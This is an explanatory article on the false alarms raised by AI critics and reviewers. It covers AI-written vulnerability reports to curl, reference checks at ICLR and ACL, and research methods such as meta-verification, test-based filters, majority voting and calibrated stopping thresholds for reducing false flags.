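LWN describes several remedies Stenberg tried. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat, but the reports kept coming. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* recounts that seven arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. The project had received 20 since the start of the year, and although some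 described real bugs, none described a vulnerability. It closed the bounty at the end of the month.

### Better reports and more of them

The invented reports largely disappeared within a few months. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) dates the change to March, when curl returned to HackerOne, the platform it had used for the bounty. The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities rose to 15% or 16%, at least as high as before AI tools became common. Many more of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs than before.

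Ending the payments may have driven off people who hoped for easy money, but it can't fully explain the trend. Stenberg asked other maintainers whether they had noticed it too, and people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said yes. The informal poll reached only those who happened to see it. Still, the tools had clearly improved, since nearly every report to curl now involved AI and most were of high quality.

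The better reports created more work because there were so many of them. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl was receiving more than one a day, which he estimated was twice the 2025 rate and four or five times the 2024 rate. His wife had expressed concern about his working hours for the first time. By late November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as came through the bounty in its first six years.

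Two scans of curl by Anthropic models show what the remaining false flags look like. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a report on 178,000 lines of code by Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first released only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding security flaws. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, also by Stenberg, gives the curl team's verdicts on 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which arrived in a single email on November 5 from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for important free software.

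| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's scanning service, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

The Mythos report called all five of its findings "confirmed" and said the model had rechecked each one against the source code. After several hours' work, the curl team disagreed about four. Three described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fourth was a bug with no effect on security. The report also listed about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Mythos was therefore much better at finding defects than at judging which were dangerous.

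The larger scan had the same weakness. Only 11% of the vulnerabilities it claimed were real, but 91% pointed to some genuine problem, so its precision is low or excellent depending on which a reader counts as correct. The curl team had also recently raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it would probably have confirmed a few more of the 45 a year earlier.

One of the 45 findings was backwards on a security question, and its suggested patch would have replaced safe code with code that contained the vulnerability the finding warned about. A maintainer who trusted the other 44 findings and applied the patches without reading them would have made curl less secure.

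Many of the valid findings were of little use. Stenberg complains of models that combine curl's options in sequences no real application would use, then report the result as a vulnerability. Each confirmed vulnerability requires a public advisory, and the organisations that use curl then have to decide whether it affects them. Since October 26, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, so more volunteers can help assess them. This lets attackers see some flaws sooner, but the team accepted that risk because it was close to being overwhelmed.

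The same maintainers are happy with the AI tools that comment on their proposed changes. Stenberg writes that these bots are sometimes wrong, but their mistakes are easy to dismiss, and more often they find something worth fixing. A bot's comment concerns a few lines the author has just written and still remembers. A vulnerability report may run to hundreds of lines about code that nobody has touched for years, and ignoring it could leave billions of devices exposed.

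### What each real vulnerability cost

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much time curl spent on unconfirmed reports for each real vulnerability. According to Stenberg, each report takes three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The table assumes 3.5 hours per report, equivalent to three and a half people for an hour each. For 2026, it uses a confirmation rate of 15% and seven reports a week, the number in Stenberg's weekly email of April 11, 2026.

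| | First half of 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Unconfirmed reports per week | 1.9 | 6 |
| Hours per week spent on them | 7 | 21 |
| Unconfirmed reports per real vulnerability | 19 | 5.7 |
| Hours spent on them per real vulnerability | 67 | 20 |

Precision tripled, and the time spent per real vulnerability fell by about 70%. But the weekly workload still tripled, because there were more than three times as many reports. For a team with fixed hours, the total workload matters as much as precision. These reports would have taken up all the time of seven volunteers working three hours a week each.

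Whether the reports were worth reading depends on the value of a real vulnerability. Assuming a rate of $100 an hour, dismissing unconfirmed reports cost about $6,700 per vulnerability in 2025 and about $2,000 in 2026. The average bounty was only about $1,100, so bounties were a small part of the programme's cost. Even $6,700 would be cheap for a serious flaw in software with billions of installations, but it would be expensive for a flaw that no user is ever likely to encounter, like many of the recent findings.

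The estimate is sensitive to the assumed time per report. At 1.5 hours per report, the 2025 figure falls from 67 hours to about 29, and at 12 hours it rises to 228. The 2026 column uses the same time per report as 2025, although reports have become longer. They also now often include a working demonstration of the flaw, which should make them quicker to check.

Not every unconfirmed report is a waste of time. About 43% of the reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug. If those count as useful, only about 42% of the reports were worthless, or three a week. The team would then spend about 10 hours a week dismissing worthless reports, or two and a half hours for each useful one. A false comment in code review takes far less time to dismiss. OpenAI's reviewer leaves about nine comments that produce no change for every ten that do. If dismissing one took five minutes, developers would spend four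 and a half minutes on false comments for each useful one.

### Reference checks at ICLR 2026

A false flag on a conference paper can hurt the paper's authors more than the person who has to check the flag. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, announced a policy that authors who use language models are responsible for whatever the models produce, including invented references. It then searched the submissions for such references.

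In a retrospective, the organisers of ICLR (2026) describe an automated system that extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search. They say that it had a "significant false positive rate". For instance, it flagged references to papers in other languages if the submission's authors had translated the titles into English, because a search for the translated title would not find the original. Such errors mainly affect authors who cite work from outside the English-speaking world.

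The organisers therefore did not let the system reject any paper. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, looked at the flagged references first. The programme chairs then checked them all, so at least three people reviewed each affected paper. If they confirmed that a reference was invented, they rejected the paper without considering its scientific merits. Authors who believed this was a mistake could appeal.

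ICLR does not say how many references the system flagged, how many of those were invented or how many appeals succeeded. It received 19,525 valid submissions and rejected 779 (4%) for breaking its rules, an unspecified number of them for invented references. "Significant false positive rate" could mean that the system flagged a large share of the genuine references or that a large share of its flags were wrong. The second is perhaps more likely. If each submission had 50 references, flagging even 4% of the genuine ones, about the lowest rate that Kim and colleagues measured, would have produced about 39,000 false flags, which is a lot for the programme chairs to check by hand.

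Another count comes from GPTZero, which sells a tool for detecting invented references. It scanned 300 ICLR submissions and published a list of 50 that each had at least one reference a person had confirmed was invented. At the same rate, about 3,250 submissions to the whole conference would have been affected, four times as many as ICLR rejected for all breaches combined. GPTZero expected to find only hundreds, so the 300 were probably not a representative sample. Some authors may also have withdrawn their papers before ICLR could reject them. In total, 5,042 submissions were withdrawn for any reason.

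ACL, a major conference on language technology, ran its automated check much later, on the final versions of papers it had already accepted for 2026. ACL says that senior organisers reviewed every flagged citation to confirm that the reference did not exist, and that the conference then rejected more than 100 papers. These papers had passed scientific review, so a false flag the organisers missed would have taken away a publication the authors had earned.

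## Ways to cut false alarms and what they cost

ICLR and ACL had people check their software's flags before rejecting a paper. Few users of AI critics have the time or money to do that for every flag, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce false alarms with less human effort. Some of these only raise the critic's threshold for flagging an error, which makes it miss more errors. Others make the critic better at telling errors from correct work, usually by giving it more information or more computing time.

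The false-alarm rate alone can't show whether a remedy improved the critic's discrimination or only raised its threshold. Suppose a critic flags 90% of faulty items and 15% of correct ones. On the normal-curve assumption, raising its threshold until it flagged only 5% of correct items would lower its detection rate to 75%, and raising it until it flagged 1% would lower detection to about 50%. A remedy has improved discrimination only if the critic detects more faulty items than this at the same false-alarm rate.

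Changing the prompt mostly moves the threshold for flagging an error. Yang and colleagues used three different prompts to make Llama 3 8B reconsider its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. As before, the false-alarm rate is the share of right answers the model changed, and the detection rate is the share of wrong answers it changed. The last two columns are calculated from these rates.

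| Prompt | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 14.0% | 29.8% | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Encourages confidence | 3.9% | 8.9% | 0.42 | 1.55 |
| Asks for errors | 45.4% | 62.3% | 0.43 | −0.10 |

The prompt encouraging confidence prevented most false alarms but also most corrections. Discrimination between right and wrong answers (d′) was poor with all three prompts. Worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. When more examples showed a model keeping a right answer, Llama kept more right answers and fixed fewer wrong ones.

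### Checking that the reported errors exist

Shao and colleagues added meta-verification, their second check on reported errors, by changing the reward for their critic of proofs. The critic gave each proof a score of 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. Its original reward was

R_format · R_score,

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't, and R_score is 1 minus the difference between the critic's score and a human expert's. Neither term depends on whether the reported errors exist, so invented ones cost the critic nothing.

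Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critic's analyses too, according to whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. They trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these grades, and then trained the critic with the reward

R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade. Because the terms are multiplied, an analysis with a grade of 0 earns nothing, even if its score for the proof is exactly right.

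The average grade of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise may reflect the critic learning what the meta-verifier accepts, because the meta-verifier gave those grades and the critic had been trained to earn high ones. The unchanged accuracy also suggests that the critic did not become much better at telling sound proofs from flawed ones. The training mainly made its explanations more truthful, which helps anyone repairing a flawed proof but doesn't necessarily keep a sound one from being rejected.

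A second check can also remove false alarms directly, by discarding flags it fails to confirm. Shao and colleagues used their meta-verifier this way to label new proofs for training. The critic analysed each proof several times, and when an analysis reported a problem, the meta-verifier judged that analysis several times. An analysis counted only if most of those judgements confirmed it, and a proof received a low score only if enough analyses counted. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling. They report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements but give no figures.

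One argument for a second check is that checking a reported error is easier than finding one, because the checker knows where to look. If so, the second check can improve discrimination. Suppose it confirms 95% of true flags and 20% of false ones. A critic that flagged 90% of faulty items and 15% of correct ones would flag 85.5% and 3% after the second check. Raising the critic's threshold to reach the same false-alarm rate would instead have lowered detection to 67%. If 2% of items are faulty, the second check would raise precision from 11% to 37%. It can lower detection but not raise it, because it adds no flags of its own.

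*CAPE* (Ball, 2025) reports that meta-verification cut the rate at which critics invented problems from 19% to 4%. This is weak support, because the paper comes from a company promoting its own method and doesn't explain how it measured the figure. It also doesn't report how many real problems this second check threw out.

### Running the critic's own fix

Some flags can be tested by running code, without asking another model to judge them. When a critic rejects a program and proposes a repair, Jin and Chen run both versions and compare the results. They use the tests that come with each collection of programs, plus extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

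| Original program | Critic's repaired version | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same outputs | Withdraw the flag |
| Passes | Fails | Withdraw the flag |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the flag |
| Fails | Fails | Use only the collection's own tests and ask the critic again, up to twice |

If the last case is still unresolved after two more attempts, the filter keeps the flag. Jin and Chen applied this filter to the prompt for a verdict, an explanation and a repair, which had produced the most false alarms. The table shows the results on HumanEval.

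| Critic | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 23.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 8.7% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% | 27.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% | 16.5% | 3.7% | 5.5% |

For GPT-4o, the filter withdrew about 78 false alarms and let through three buggy programs. Claude's d′ rose from about 2.2 to 3.2, a much larger improvement in discrimination than any prompt change produced. Gemini's misses fell, but the filter can't reduce misses because it only withdraws flags, so the two sets of results probably differ in some other way too. The average false-alarm rate fell from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs, the other two collections.

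This experiment favored the filter because it used the tests that come with the programs, which help define what counts as correct. A developer with tests that good could run them without a critic. The reference programs should all pass those tests, so many of the remaining false alarms probably arose because GPT-4o's extra tests expected wrong outputs. When tests cover too few cases, a buggy program can pass them, so the filter is more likely to withdraw a correct flag. Jin and Chen blame limited test coverage for the extra misses on QuixBugs, where four of the five critics each let through one more buggy program out of 40.

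They also suggest a rule that would need fewer resources, but they did not test it. A critic would have to quote the requirement that a program breaks and give an input on which it fails. Many of the false alarms in their study included no such input, so the rule would have blocked them. It would also cause some misses, because a critic that found a real bug but couldn't construct a failing input would not be able to report it.

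### Repeating the check

Running a critic several times can raise or lower the false-alarm rate, depending on how its user combines the results. If a piece of work must pass every check, each extra check is another chance for a false alarm. With a false-alarm rate of *f* and *k* independent checks, correct work survives with probability

(1 − *f*)^*k*.

When *f* is 5%, correct work has a 77% chance of passing five checks without a flag and a 4% chance of passing 64. Under a majority vote, a single stray flag isn't enough to reject an item. The table assumes that each check flags 5% of correct items and 70% of faulty ones, and that the checks err independently.

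| Rule | Correct items rejected | Faulty items rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 70% |
| Five checks, reject on any flag | 23% | 99.8% |
| Five checks, reject on three or more flags | 0.1% | 84% |
| 64 checks, reject on any flag | 96% | nearly 100% |

Requiring an answer to pass every check has the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging errors, in that the critic catches more errors but raises more false alarms. A majority vote of five checks reduces both missed errors and false alarms, but takes five times as much computing. It works only if each check is more likely than not to flag a given error. If each check independently had a 40% chance of catching an error, the majority would catch it only 32% of the time.

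Checks by the same model are unlikely to err independently, since a model that misreads a step once may misread it every time. Suppose the critic flags 4% of correct items on every check, and each of the rest about 1% of the time. Its false-alarm rate on a single check is still 5%, but a majority vote would only reduce it to about 4%, because voting can't remove an alarm that the critic always repeats. If items had to pass 64 checks, 49% of correct ones would survive, compared with 4% if the checks were independent. The requirement would also catch fewer errors than it would with independent checks, because an error that the critic never flags passes all 64.

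*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that suggest how strong this effect is. To produce labels for training critics of mathematical reasoning, the researchers had one model check each solution 16 times and took the majority vote on every step. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's labels. A single check agreed with them on 76% of these steps and the majority vote on 89%, so voting removed about half of the disagreements. If the checks had erred independently and every step had been equally hard, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreements were therefore probably mistakes that the model repeated, though the researchers may have mislabelled some steps.

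Critics trained on step labels chosen by majority vote scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for those trained on labels from single checks. Having the model criticise and revise one check also helped, but less than voting. These scores combine accuracy on correct and faulty solutions, so they don't show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Critics trained on labels from a checker that had seen the correct final answer scored slightly lower than those trained on majority votes, at 66.4. Seeing the answer misled the checker, which flagged sound steps in solutions that reached a wrong answer and passed flawed steps in solutions that reached the right one.

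Rejection matters less when a model can revise its work and resubmit it. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad and check its own proofs. The checker had to separate errors that break a proof from steps that need more justification. An optional review deleted mistaken flags from the checker's report. The model revised the proof and the checker checked it again, until a proof passed five times. With each of three leading models, the system solved five of the six problems. The same models had scored between 21% and 38% when they wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best.

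If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, 23% of correct proofs would fail the first set of five checks, but about 5% would fail both that set and a second one after revision, assuming the revision keeps the proof correct. Repeated attempts also give flawed proofs more chances to pass. If each check misses an error 30% of the time, a flawed proof has a 0.2% chance of passing all five checks on one attempt and about a 2.4% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

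Huang and Yang also argue that false alarms can be useful. The model's instructions encourage it to rewrite any passage it thinks was wrongly flagged, so that the checker won't misunderstand it again. Huang and Yang say that this improves the presentation, and that nearly everything the checker called a critical error needed some revision. They did not measure the checker's error rates or count how often a false alarm improved or damaged a proof. Their argument applies better to proofs than to short answers, because a proof can become clearer while remaining correct, but a model that doubts a correct number can do little except defend it or change it.

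Shao and colleagues used a much stricter standard for the hardest problems. Their system kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote and checked the proofs. The system fully solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition, and those 11 proofs passed every check.

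A correct proof has an even chance of passing 64 independent checks only if the false-alarm rate is no more than about 1.1%. But the system only needed one proof to pass. With 64 correct proofs and a 5% false-alarm rate, there would still be a 91% chance that at least one passed. A system that can make many attempts can therefore tolerate a critic that rejects most correct work, although it uses more computing time.

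### Setting a limit on false alarms

A developer can decide how many false alarms are acceptable and calculate the threshold from that, rather than choosing it by trial and error. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. A critic scores each step so that a run heading for a wrong result can be stopped early. Checking after every step raises the risk of a false alarm, as other repeated checks do, because any of the checks could stop a run that would have succeeded.

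A critic whose scores are accurate probabilities can still raise far more false alarms than a developer intends, as an example from Sadhuka and colleagues shows. Suppose that a critic gives 19,800 of 20,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 200 a 50% chance, and that both figures are accurate. Then 99 of the low-scoring runs and 100 of the high-scoring runs would succeed if allowed to finish. A developer who wants a false-alarm rate of 1% might stop every run with less than a 1% chance of success. This would stop 99 of the 199 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%, even though nearly every flagged run would have failed.

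E-valuator uses past runs whose results are known. It calculates how much more common a sequence of scores is among failed runs than among successful ones:

M = p(scores so far, if the run fails) / p(scores so far, if the run succeeds).

If M is 10, the scores so far are ten times as likely in a run that will fail as in one that will succeed. M can rise or fall during a run, so the method records the highest value each successful past run reached. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, it sets the threshold above about 95% of these maximums, with some extra margin because the past runs are only a sample. Using the maximum accounts for every step at which a run could have been stopped.

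The guarantee combines a limit on the false-alarm rate, α, with a chance, δ, that an unlucky sample produces a threshold that breaks the limit. Setting the threshold requires at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs. With δ at 5%, that means 59 runs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. With fewer runs, the method never flags anything, so it raises no false alarms but also catches no errors.

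Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of questions. The table shows their results on HotpotQA with a limit of 40%, which is far too loose for most purposes but allows a comparison. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when the critic's score falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% | 0.74 |
| Critic's score with a guaranteed threshold | 12% | 36% | 0.82 |
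| E-valuator | 31% | 78% | 1.27 |

Applying a guaranteed threshold to the critic's ordinary score kept false alarms within the limit, but the critic caught far fewer errors, and its ability to tell correct work from incorrect work barely changed. E-valuator also improved that ability, because it uses the whole history of scores, not just the latest one.

False alarms still reduced accuracy when E-valuator stopped runs early to save computing time. On a set of mathematics problems, it cut the amount of text used by 16%, but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%, a loss of about 14% of the right answers.

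The guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the past ones. A change to the agent, the critic or the kind of task requires collecting new results and recalculating the threshold. The guarantee also limits only the false-alarm rate and doesn't ensure high precision, the share of flags that are correct. If only 2% of runs fail, a critic with a 5% false-alarm rate that detects 78% of failures would still be wrong about three out of every four times it flags a run.

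### Training models to keep right answers

A developer can also train a model to respond better to its own criticism. Yang and colleagues converted ordinary question-and-answer examples into two kinds of training example. Both show the model a question with an answer, but one kind teaches it to keep a right answer and the other teaches it to replace a wrong answer with the right one. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, on each kind separately and on a mixture. The table shows the results on BoolQ.

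| Training examples | Right answers changed | Wrong answers fixed | Accuracy before and after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions and answers | 24.2% | 42.8% | 63.6% → 63.8% |
| Keeping right answers | 0.9% | 1.0% | 53.8% → 53.8% |
| Fixing wrong answers | 98.7% | 98.9% | 58.8% → 41.5% |
| Both kinds | 16.3% | 57.8% | 62.4% → 74.0% |

When trained on only one kind of example, the model learned to keep nearly every answer or change nearly every answer, whether or not it was right. The mixture improved both rates, which changing the prompt had not done, and raised d′ from about 0.5 to 1.2. On school mathematics problems, the mixture also improved both rates compared with ordinary training. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model kept more of its right answers but fixed slightly fewer wrong ones.

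The mixture made first answers slightly less accurate on two of the three tests. Adding ordinary examples largely solved this. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024. SCoRe trains self-correction by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

Shao and colleagues also used rewards to train their proof-writing model to judge its own work. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws. The reward gives 76% of its weight to the quality of the proof and 24% to the model's assessment of it. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, while the same proof with a false alarm that scores it 0 earns only 0.76. A completely flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model identifies the flaws and nothing if it claims the proof is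 correct. The model therefore loses 0.24 whether it invents a fatal flaw or hides one. However, the separate critic decides which proofs are correct, so its false alarms can still teach the model to doubt sound work.

### Leaving answers alone

A model could also revise only the answers it is least sure of. If its confidence is accurate, it should leave an answer alone when that confidence is above its break-even accuracy (for example, 86%). This assumes it revises answers equally well at every level of confidence. The rule also needs a confidence measure that separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure Li and colleagues tested on challenged answers was barely better than chance at this, so using it would prevent useful revisions almost as often as harmful ones.

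Long and colleagues tried to stop needless checks while a model was still reasoning, since most of the rechecks they had examined changed nothing. They collected 10,000 past rechecks and had GPT-5 label each one as necessary if it corrected an error or unnecessary if it confirmed the model's existing result. When a model began a new recheck, their system looked up the 30 most similar past cases. If more than 80% of those had been unnecessary, the system inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. The table shows average accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems.

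| Model | Normal reasoning | All detected rechecks discouraged | Only likely needless ones discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Discouraging every recheck shortened the reasoning by 11% to 13% but lowered accuracy for all three models, which suggests the rechecks had fixed more answers than they spoiled. Selectively discouraging rechecks shortened the reasoning by 8% to 9% and kept accuracy within a point of normal. The small accuracy gains for two of the models may be due to chance.

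The selective version mainly saves effort. Long and colleagues' two labels don't cover a recheck that replaces a right result with a wrong one, so the system had no examples from which to learn to recognise a false alarm. It also didn't intervene at steps where the model reconsidered its whole approach, as DeepSeek-R1-32B did when it abandoned its correct count of 220.
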